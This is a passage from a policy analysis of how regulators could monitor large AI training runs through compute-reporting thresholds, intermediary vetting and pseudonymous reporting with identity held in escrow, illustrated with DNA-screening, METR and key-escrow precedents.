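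| 10^24 | 700,000 | 1 month | 10 years |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 3 days | 1 year |

With a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, a provider could ignore almost every university, hospital and start-up among its customers. But the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes in two ways that have opposite effects.

As chips get faster and developers spend more, more models pass any fixed threshold, much as inflation has pushed more cash transactions over the $10,000 reporting threshold. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the number of such models added each year to increase.

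Meanwhile, developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute, so dangerous abilities may appear in models that never reach the threshold. Nothing similar happens with cash. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over the three years since the 2023 order, that would compound to a factor of 216, so a model that once took 10^26 operations would now take about 5 × 10^23, or two weeks on 1,000 H100s. Compounding magnifies any error in the estimate, but even if the true rate were fourfold, the factor would be 64 and the same model would need about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, still far below the threshold.

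Anthropic reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used less than 10^26 operations. A reporting rule that counted each training run separately and used the 2023 threshold would have missed them. The threshold would still be useful if a provider counted all of a customer's operations, including experiments and inference, because the provider would then notice a developer of Anthropic's size. It would learn that the developer is very large, but not which of its models matter.

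The word "most" also means that the largest models may have used more. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worries that dangerous training runs may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that recent improvements would cut this to about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan reports that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. But if Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the strongest models, with little margin for another year of progress.

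Capacity thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. It takes about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP, fewer than half the number of H100s required. Each new generation of chips will bring smaller clusters under the November rule unless the bureau raises the threshold.

### Lowering, indexing or adding to the threshold

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 reduces privacy less than the tenfold change suggests. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, it roughly doubles the number of models covered, and the student with eight chips would still need a century to reach it. But the number of customers covered could rise faster than the number of models, because a provider's total includes inference. A firm serving a chatbot from 800 H100s could pass 10^25 operations within a year or so without training anything, and would then have to explain its computing use. The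 loss of privacy grows steeply at lower thresholds, and a small company could reach 10^23 operations in a weekend.

In Washington, the objection to the threshold has been more about money than privacy. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes safety obligations for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a draft bill based on the same threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

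Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison, since several leading Claude models were evidently within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks's worry about cost has more force, but it concerns the duties triggered by crossing the threshold, such as testing a model and publishing a safety framework, which take staff. A provider's report of a customer's total compute costs the customer very little, so a regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold for reports than for safety duties. It could also ask for less information at the lower level. For example, a report could give only the size and dates of a run at 10^25 and add the customer's name at 10^26. Short reports on 200 runs may well expose less customer data than the long reports in the 2024 proposal would have exposed on 50.

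Indexing means changing the threshold regularly by some rule, and the rule determines who loses privacy. One option is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it tracks a constant level of capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations in late 2023 would fall to about 2 × 10^21 by late 2029, which eight H100s could reach in about eight days. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold this way would end up collecting reports on students, and the scheme would become a system of standing records.

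The other option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. It keeps the burden on a few wealthy developers, but it stops covering older capabilities as they become cheap, including any that are dangerous. Publishing a threshold equal to one-tenth of the largest run would also let anyone calculate the size of that run, which its developer may consider a trade secret. Rounding the threshold to a power of ten, or updating it only once a year, would hide most of this information.

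Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold itself as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The currency-transaction threshold went unchanged for half a century, which suggests that a fixed review date is worth having even if the first few reviews change nothing.

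A regulator can also keep the threshold and add other triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, since some high-compute models are of little concern and some low-compute ones could be dangerous. It suggests that other regulation can partly deal with the dangerous low-compute models. The 2023 order's threshold of 10^23 for biological models was aimed at some of these. Providers can't apply such a trigger from billing data, because it depends on what the training data contains. They would have to ask every customer above 10^23 whether it works with biological sequences, and largely trust the answer.

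Anthropic's proposal uses thresholds for revenue and research spending. These figures are easier to establish for large companies, many of which publish their accounts, than for privately held start-ups, which would have to disclose them. Such thresholds would also exempt a small, well-equipped group that trained a dangerous model on little money. That may be acceptable when the aim is to spare start-ups expensive duties, but it works poorly for early warning, because the regulator hopes to notice unfamiliar developers.

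Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. Pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, is one possible way to measure progress more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Labs have rarely published their loss figures, and a provider can't calculate them without access to the model. A regulator that used loss or capability tests as a trigger would have to get the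 results from developers, and would still need the provider's compute total to find developers who hadn't reported.

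## Letting an intermediary vet customers and pass on only its conclusions

When a customer meets the threshold for closer review, an intermediary can examine the customer's records and send the regulator only its conclusion. The bills, ownership charts and utilization figures then stay with the intermediary.

### From evidence to verdict

Suppose a rule requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to declare the run. The vetting would go as follows:

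1. The regulator publishes the rule in enough detail that two competent checkers with the same records would reach the same answer. The rule has to specify, for example, how to estimate utilization and over what period to add up a customer's operations.
2. The customer gives the intermediary its evidence: proof of identity and ownership, a statement of what the chips are for, and permission to read its bills at every provider it uses.
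3. The intermediary estimates the number of operations and applies the rule.
4. It sends the regulator "compliant", "not compliant" or "refer", with a case number, the date and the version of the rule.
5. It seals the evidence and keeps it for a fixed period, so that someone can repeat the check.

The intermediary reports "refer" when it can't settle a case, such as when the bills don't show whether a total above the threshold came from one run or several. An intermediary that worries about losing customers will be tempted to call such cases compliant, while one that worries about fines may refer almost everyone. The regulator should therefore monitor the share of customers referred.

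Even a one-word verdict can reveal information about a customer. If the intermediary vets only customers above 10^25 operations, listing a company as "compliant" reveals that it uses a great deal of compute. The intermediary could instead identify compliant customers only by case number, and name those that fail or need further investigation.

The intermediary's verdict is enough when the regulator needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country or whether a developer's declared compute matches its bills. For early warning, the regulator also needs the size and date of an unusual run, so the intermediary would have to pass on these facts along with its verdict.

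### Who could do the vetting

| Intermediary | What it sees | Who pays it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Its own customers' identities, bills and hardware readings | Customers, through the price of computing | The regulator, through spot checks or licensing |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the customer or the law lets it see, possibly at several providers | Usually the audited company, though a levy is possible | The regulator, which can accredit it and repeat its work |
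| Industry body | Records pooled from member providers | Members, through fees | Its members and the regulator |
| Government of the customer's country | Company registers and whatever providers report to it | Taxpayers | Its own courts and legislature, and partner governments if it agrees |

The compute provider is a natural first choice of intermediary because it already holds most of the data, so no new party would have to see it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending the government all their metrics. But a provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing. If a developer split a run among three providers, each could honestly report that the developer was compliant even if the run as a whole broke the rules.

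An industry body could add up the totals. But its members compete for the same customers, so it would need its own staff and strict rules against showing one member another's customer list.

For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose going through the customer's own government. An American provider would report a French customer to the French authorities, who would share agreed information with the US government. This could avoid a legal conflict, since the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for moving personal data from the European Union to the United States. But it depends on the US government trusting the other government's assessment. A government may be lenient with a leading domestic company, and the US government is unlikely to accept the Chinese government's assessment of a Chinese company, the main target of American export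 controls.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They want to avoid making parts of dangerous viruses, but a customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences is sensitive too. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that compares orders with the list while keeping both private. The manufacturer's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles them with the help of several key servers, none of which can read the pieces or holds the whole key. It then sends the scrambled pieces to a database of hazards scrambled in the same way, so identical pieces still match. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

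Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs, the units of DNA length, from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41 percent of the genes, all of them closely related to the hazards they matched. An order with no match reveals little more than its length to the database.

The manufacturer also receives a signed, timestamped receipt showing how many pieces the system checked and which version of the database it used. If someone later misuses the DNA, the manufacturer can produce the receipt as evidence that it screened the order properly. A compute provider could keep a similar receipt for each verdict, and would have reason to if it were liable for careless vetting.

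SecureDNA keeps orders secret from the screening service, but the manufacturer still reads them in full, and a dishonest manufacturer can skip the check. A compute scheme would have the same weakness if it relied on the provider to run the check. Matching sequences against a list is also more clear-cut than deciding whether two jobs were part of one training run.

Privacy-preserving systems also need auditing. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found, in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, that SecureDNA's central servers could not verify who they were communicating with, which weakened the limits meant to protect the hazard list. The underlying cryptography was sound, and version 1.1.0 fixed the main flaw. But the written descriptions were inadequate, so the researchers had to work out how the system operated partly from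 its source code. A regulator should insist on a full specification and an outside review before relying on such a system's verdicts.

DNA screening was voluntary for years. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, screened an estimated 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. On November 5, 2026, the US government began requiring federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, describes worries that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has less than a year and too little money to implement it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that extending the policy to other buyers is up to Congress. A compute scheme that used approved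 intermediaries would also need someone with the staff to approve them, and if it were tied to federal funding, it would not cover developers that take none.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest precedent in AI is a 2026 assessment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

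METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was conducted under terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can't fully check METR's estimate, but they know how much of it they are taking on trust. An intermediary could attach a similar note to its verdict on a customer's compute use, explaining which kinds of records it relied on and which of those the regulator has not seen.

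Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive data that the company can't publish. A compute regulator is likely to want the same information.

METR saw both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, which gave it information that outsiders could not have found. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models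 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

However, METR had no published rule to apply, and its question was much harder than how many operations a customer has used. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI. Compute totals are far easier to verify, because two checkers with the same records should get nearly the same number. A verdict without its supporting evidence may therefore be acceptable for the size of a run, but much less so for whether a model is dangerous.

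### When the provider and the developer are the same firm

Google trains models in its own data centers. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reporting in such cases, because both parties profit from rapid progress. A provider shouldn't be the only one to vet itself or a company it has invested in.

An outside auditor needs evidence that the firm doesn't control. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would show how much computing the firm could have done. Suppose the registry shows that a developer owns 20,000 H100s, and the developer claims to have used less than 10^26 operations in a year. At peak speed the chips could have performed about 6 × 10^26, so the claim implies average utilization below 16 percent. Chips may well sit idle that much while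 a firm is still installing them, so low utilization doesn't prove the claim false, but it gives the auditor good reason to ask for power records and installation dates.

Heim and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, who may know about runs missing from the records. In the longer term, governments could license compute providers and make the license, or access to the newest chips, depend on honest reporting and enough independence from customers. They could also use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships between providers and customers. These measures would take much longer to put in place than an outside audit of in-house computing.

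### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, it has social ties to Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

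METR took no payment for the assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. The most relevant problem for compute oversight is that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. A statutory auditor would need a legal right to complete such checks.

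However, an evaluator can criticize a company and still be invited back, at least when the company wants outside scrutiny. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access that autumn. A developer hiding a large run would presumably be less welcoming.

The usual remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The regulator could collect a levy from large developers, assign and pay the auditors itself, and bar them from working for a company they have recently audited. It could also rotate them every few years, but this weakens privacy because each new auditor learns the company's secrets. Rotating individuals within one firm would expose the data to fewer organizations, but the firm would still want to keep the contract.

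### How a regulator can test a bare verdict

A regulator that receives only the word "compliant" can't tell a careful check from no check at all. Its best protection is to repeat some checks, chosen at random after the intermediary has submitted its verdicts. Otherwise, the intermediary could prepare clean files for the cases it expects the regulator to open. The intermediary can also send a cryptographic hash of each file with its verdict. This is a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer match the hash, which reveals practically nothing about long, detailed records.

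Suppose an intermediary issues 200 verdicts a year and the regulator re-checks 20 at random. If ten verdicts are false, the regulator has about a 66 percent chance of re-checking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 10 percent. Random re-checks are therefore much better at catching habitual carelessness than a single favor for an important customer. Liability can partly make up for this weakness. If a false verdict is worth $10 million to the intermediary and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

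Another way to check DNA screening is to place test orders and see which providers catch them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 goal of having 90 percent of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic exercises. A large training run would cost a regulator far too much to stage as a test. But it could send an intermediary invented usage records for which the regulator already knows the right answer, or have a test customer apply with a concealed parent company in an embargoed country.

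The regulator also needs a way to see the evidence when the intermediary's conclusion looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full METR report. A compute law could specify in advance when officials may read a customer's file on the intermediary's premises, without taking a copy.

### A new store of secrets

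When the compute provider vets customers, the sensitive records stay roughly where they were. But a separate auditor that covers five developers may end up holding the training plans of all five, and probably has a smaller security team than any of them. METR (2026) reports two security incidents earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

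Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the provider's machines and taking away only the verdict and the hash. The provider would then keep the sealed file, which is safe enough if the regulator already has the hash. The provider could still pretend to have lost an awkward file, so the law should treat a missing file as a failed check. Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace the intermediary for some questions.

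### When a private search becomes a government search

In the United States, giving providers more vetting to do could also make them agents of the government, bound by the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company becomes an agent, and Lu finds that lower courts use several. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits consider whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company can become an agent just because the government compelled the search.

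The main precedents come from the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online platforms to report any they discover but not to look for it. In *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files by choice. In *United States v. Bebris*, the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reason for monitoring. A provider that has to examine every large customer and report a conclusion looks much more like a government agent than one that only reports runs it already knows about. An auditor appointed by law would have even more trouble claiming a business reason of its own.

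An intermediary that becomes a government agent can still vet customers legally, but the Fourth Amendment then applies. This matters only if the intermediary examines something in which the customer has a protected expectation of privacy. Lu expects usage figures to get little protection, so courts would probably uphold vetting based on bills, while vetting based on encrypted training data might require a warrant. The customer's consent could help justify the vetting, but Lu thinks agreeing to a provider's terms of service counts as consent only if the terms are specific and clear.

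After a "refer" verdict, the law limits what officials may look at next. Without a warrant, the government can generally repeat a private search but can't go beyond it. Courts disagree about how this applies to automated flags. The Ninth Circuit held that officials went too far when they opened files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officials to open files in similar cases. If a classifier alone produced the referral, officials would be safer getting a warrant before they open any of the customer's code or data.

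## Reporting under a pseudonym with the identity held in escrow

To get early warning of an unusual training run, a regulator needs more than a verdict of "compliant", but it can learn the run's size and dates without learning the customer's name. A pseudonymous report replaces the name with a code. An escrow agent, separate from the regulator, keeps the record of which customer each code refers to and may disclose a customer's identity only under stated conditions.

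No compute-reporting law appears to work this way, though the cryptography it would need is decades old. The 2024 American proposal called for named reports, and developers report under their own names under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Heim and colleagues don't propose pseudonymous codes or escrow either, but they suggest that providers give regulators general usage figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires their disclosure.

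### From verified customer to coded report

The idea of escrowing an identity comes from *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997). One of its examples is a parking garage, which needs to know that a driver is authorized to enter but not who the driver is. If someone commits a murder there one night, the owner and the police have good reason to find out who was inside. Kilian and Petrank argue that all-or-nothing identification leads to less privacy, because whoever controls the entrance will demand full identification in advance in case something goes wrong. The long list of identity fields in the 2024 proposal is an example of such a demand.

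For compute, the procedure could go as follows:

1. When a customer reaches a tenth of the reporting threshold, the provider verifies its legal identity and ultimate owner.
2. The provider obtains a code for that company.
3. It encrypts the company's name with the escrow agent's public key. Anyone can seal a record with this key, but only the agent's private key can open it.
4. It sends the regulator the code, the sealed name, the number of operations, the number and type of chips, and the start and expected completion dates.
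5. If the case meets a condition set in the law, the regulator passes the sealed name to the escrow agent, which opens it.

The regulator can act on a report before anyone takes the customer's identity out of escrow. The provider knows who the customer is, so the regulator can quote the code to send the customer a question through the provider, or order the provider to pause the job.

The provider could itself be the escrow agent, keeping a table matching codes to names and disclosing an entry when a court orders it to. This needs no advanced cryptography and is probably the best way to start. It works badly if the provider goes bankrupt, is based abroad or belongs to the same firm as the developer. In those cases, a separate agent is worth the extra work.

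If a separate agent holds the sealed records, somebody has to check that they contain the right names. A provider might enter a wrong name by mistake or to protect a customer, and nobody would notice until the regulator needed the name. The agent could open a random sample each year, compare the names with the providers' contracts, and tell the regulator only how many were wrong.

### One-time codes and stable codes

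Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total. If every report carries a new random code, the regulator can't tell whether the reports describe three medium-sized customers or one developer that has passed 10^26. If all three providers use the same code for the developer, the regulator can add the reported amounts together.

This works only if providers report amounts well below the threshold. If reports start at 10^25 operations, a developer would need more than ten providers to complete a run of 10^26 without appearing in any report. Heim and colleagues think just finding that many providers with enough chips would be very hard. They recommend recording how fast a customer is computing as well as its total, because a developer might train part of a model at one provider and then move to the next. The regulator can estimate this speed fairly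 well from the number of chips in the report.

A stable code has the disadvantage of linking a company's reports into a history. After three years, the regulator would know the size and timing of every large run the company had made and how quickly its computing had grown. A longer history also makes it easier to guess which company is behind the code, and anyone who identifies the company can attribute every report under that code to it.

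| Type of code | Reports the regulator can add together | What one unmasking reveals |
|---|---|---|
| New code for each report | None | One report |
| New code each year | One year's, from all providers | One year's history |
| Permanent code | All | The full history and all future reports |

A yearly code seems the best compromise for early warning. Some runs will continue into the next year, so providers should report each run under the code for the year it began. A developer could still stop a run in December and resume it at another provider in January, which the regulator would see as two smaller runs by different customers.

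The code also has to belong to the ultimate parent company. Otherwise, a developer could rent chips through ten subsidiaries and receive ten codes.

### How two providers arrive at the same code

Heim and colleagues want providers to exchange information in a privacy-preserving way to catch training runs split across providers, but they don't specify how. They warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could raise commercial and antitrust problems. A keyed function would let two providers produce the same code for the same customer without telling each other anything.

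Both providers start with the same identifier for the company, such as the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier that many firms already use in financial markets. They turn it into a code with a keyed function, which mixes a secret number, the key, into the calculation. Nobody can compute or check a code without the key. If the providers used an ordinary hash, the regulator could hash every identifier in the public register and look for a match.

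If every provider had the key, a leak from any of them would allow the regulator to test guesses. It is safer for one independent body to hold the key and compute codes without seeing the identifiers. SecureDNA's key servers scramble pieces of DNA sequence on the same principle. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number:

1. A public procedure turns the company's identifier into a number, h.
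2. The provider chooses a random number r and sends the key holder h^r, which conceals h.
3. The key holder raises this to the power of its secret key, k, and returns the result.
4. The provider reverses the effect of r, which leaves h^k. This is the code.

For example, suppose the prime is 23, h = 3 and k = 4, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. One provider chooses r = 2 and sends 3^2 = 9. The key holder returns 9^4, which reduces to 6, and the provider raises 6 to the sixth power to get 12. Another provider chooses r = 3 and sends 3^3 = 27, which reduces to 4. The key holder returns 4^4, which reduces to 3, and the provider raises 3 to the fourth power and also gets 12. The sixth and fourth powers reverse the squaring and cubing because the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, and 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are both one more than 11.

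The key holder has seen a 9 and a 4 and cannot tell that they concern the same company. The providers send their codes only to the regulator, so neither learns about the other's customers. In practice, the numbers would be so large that nobody could work out the key from the codes.

This arrangement fails if the regulator and the key holder cooperate, because they could compute the code for every known AI developer in seconds. The law should put them in separate institutions, and the key holder should accept only a limited number of requests, all from providers.

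### Splitting the power to open a name

A single escrow agent is a single target for hackers, bribes and political pressure. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret among n holders so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while k − 1 of them learn nothing. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, while with fewer points many different curves still fit.

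Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, here 101. The person dividing the secret picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and forms the curve q(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². Each holder receives one point on it.

| Holder (x) | 42 + 17x + 5x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
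| 3 | 138 | 37 |
| 4 | 190 | 89 |
| 5 | 252 | 50 |

The secret is the curve's value at x = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula for a parabola through three points gives q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 192 − 288 + 37 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would use different multipliers and get 6 × 96 − 8 × 37 + 3 × 89 = 547, which is also 42 modulo 101.

Holders 1 and 2 can't recover the secret by themselves. From their two shares, they can work out only that the secret equals the third share minus 96. The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the secret is too. More computing power wouldn't help them. The public-key encryption and the keyed function lack this guarantee because they are secure only while certain calculations remain too hard to do.

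In the compute scheme, the secret would be the key that opens a sealed name. The five holders might be a court, a data protection authority, an auditor, the regulator and a body chosen by AI developers. Any three could open the name, even if the other two lost their shares or refused to cooperate, but two corrupt holders could not. Shamir notes that important holders can have more shares, so a court with two would need only one other holder to agree. The holders can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by using a new curve with the same starting value. If they did this between thefts, a thief who stole one share this year and two next year could not combine them.

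Each customer's name needs its own key. If a single key opened every record, whoever assembled it for the first lawful unmasking could also read all the other names.

Alternatively, customers could report their own runs using group signatures. *Foundations of Group Signatures* credits the idea to Chaum and van Heyst, who published it in 1991. The group has one public key, and each member has a secret key for signing. Anyone can check that some member signed a message, but only the group's manager can find out which one. If verified compute customers formed such a group, a regulator would know that a declaration came from a verified customer without knowing which. Normally, only the manager can tell whether two signatures came from the same member, so, as with one-time codes, the regulator can't add up each customer's total.

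Kilian and Petrank describe a version that splits the manager's job between an issuer, who registers members, and an escrow agent, who can extract a registration number from a signature but has to ask the issuer whose number it is. Neither can unmask a member alone, and even together they can't forge a member's signature, so they couldn't frame a company for a training run it didn't do. However, if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists, the agent can't find out the member's name. The issuer could prevent this by sending the agent an updated list of names, but then the agent could unmask people by itself.

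Kilian and Petrank describe their security arguments as informal. *Foundations of Group Signatures* later supplied formal definitions. For early warning, the yearly code with a sealed name is probably the better choice because it is simpler and lets the regulator add up totals.

### When the regulator may learn the name

Cryptography can restrict who can reveal a customer's name, but lawmakers have to decide which reasons justify revealing it. Only the AI regulator should be able to request a name, and only for purposes listed in the law. If the police and tax authorities could use the same procedure, a scheme meant for a few very large training runs would become a general way of identifying companies. Those agencies can already go to the provider with a court order.

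A request should name one code and state the facts that justify opening it, for example that the code's total has passed 10^26 operations and no developer has declared a matching run. Size alone shouldn't be enough if large runs are legal. The regulator should also have to question the customer through the provider first. A customer that has already declared the run can reply with its declaration number, which settles the matter. This reply reveals little if each report has its own code, but if the code lasts a year, the reply also identifies the customer in that year's other reports.

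A judge or an independent panel should decide whether to reveal a customer's identity, and each holder should check the order before releasing a share. A judge who hears only from the regulator may approve almost every request, so the court could appoint a lawyer to argue for the unnamed customer.

The customer should normally receive notice through the provider and have perhaps two weeks to object before anyone unseals its name. The judge could postpone the notice for a fixed period if the customer seems likely to destroy evidence or move the model elsewhere. Even in an emergency, the regulator rarely needs the name within the hour, because it can quote the code to the provider and have the job paused.

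The regulator will sometimes learn a customer's name by mistake, for example because the provider miscounted the operations or the customer had declared its run under another company's name. The regulator can't unlearn the name, but it can tell the customer about the mistake, delete the name from its files, and keep the officials who saw it away from the customer's other cases. It should also replace the customer's pseudonym on past reports with random codes. The law could set a fixed payment as compensation, since a company would find it hard to prove how much it lost from the exposure of its training schedule.

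After a company is wrongly unmasked, its future reports are harder to protect, because a keyed function always gives the same code for the same company. Providers could add a version number to the company's identifier, but every provider would then need a list of the companies with new versions. That list would reveal which companies the regulator had wrongly unmasked. Changing the key for everyone each year, which is also how yearly codes would work, avoids the list, and the company's new reports would be identifiable only for the rest of that year.

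### Objections from the key-escrow debate

Security researchers have distrusted escrow since 1993, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and computers that let officials with a wiretap decrypt what they intercepted. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) explains that each chip began a conversation by sending a 128-bit field containing the chip's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key to the conversation. Officials would take the serial number to two escrow agencies, combine the shares the agencies returned, and use the result to recover the key.

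In 1994, Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip accepted any field with a valid 16-bit checksum, so a user could try fake fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. The user could then use the strong encryption while leaving officials a field that contained no usable information. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the technology was voluntary and had met its basic design objective. The government gave up on key escrow in 2000.

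A compute scheme could fail in the same way if the regulator accepted sealed names that only looked valid. But Kilian and Petrank point out that both people in a conversation lose by complying with key escrow and can usually avoid it easily, while in identity escrow at least one party, such as the garage owner, wants it to work. An independent compute provider that faces a fine for false reports has the same incentive as the garage owner. When the provider and the developer are the same firm, both would rather avoid the escrow, as with the Clipper chip.

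*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known case against escrow. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts wrote it after British and American leaders called for access to encrypted messages. One of its main objections is that secure services now delete the key to each conversation after use, so that a later break-in doesn't expose old messages, and escrow would force them to reverse this. The objection has little force for names, because providers already keep customers' names for billing and the escrow doesn't affect the encryption of models or training data. The key holder could likewise destroy each year's key after use, so that nobody could later use it to test guesses about old codes.

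Abelson and colleagues also argue that splitting the keys or storing them offline would be impractical because the police want access so quickly. An AI regulator can usually wait a week. Kilian and Petrank suggest that an escrow device could be kept in a bank vault until someone needs it, but this protection would be lost if legislators required names within minutes.

Complexity is less of a problem for compute than for messaging, where hundreds of thousands of software developers would have had to build in access. A compute scheme might involve a few dozen providers. It would still need a thorough outside review, as SecureDNA did.

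Holding identities in escrow would also create an attractive target. Abelson and colleagues describe how insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, and how Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. The regulator's log of unmasking requests would be a similar target, because it would show which developers officials suspected. Stolen names and training dates would do less harm than stolen messages, and splitting the keys makes theft harder, but neither removes the risk.

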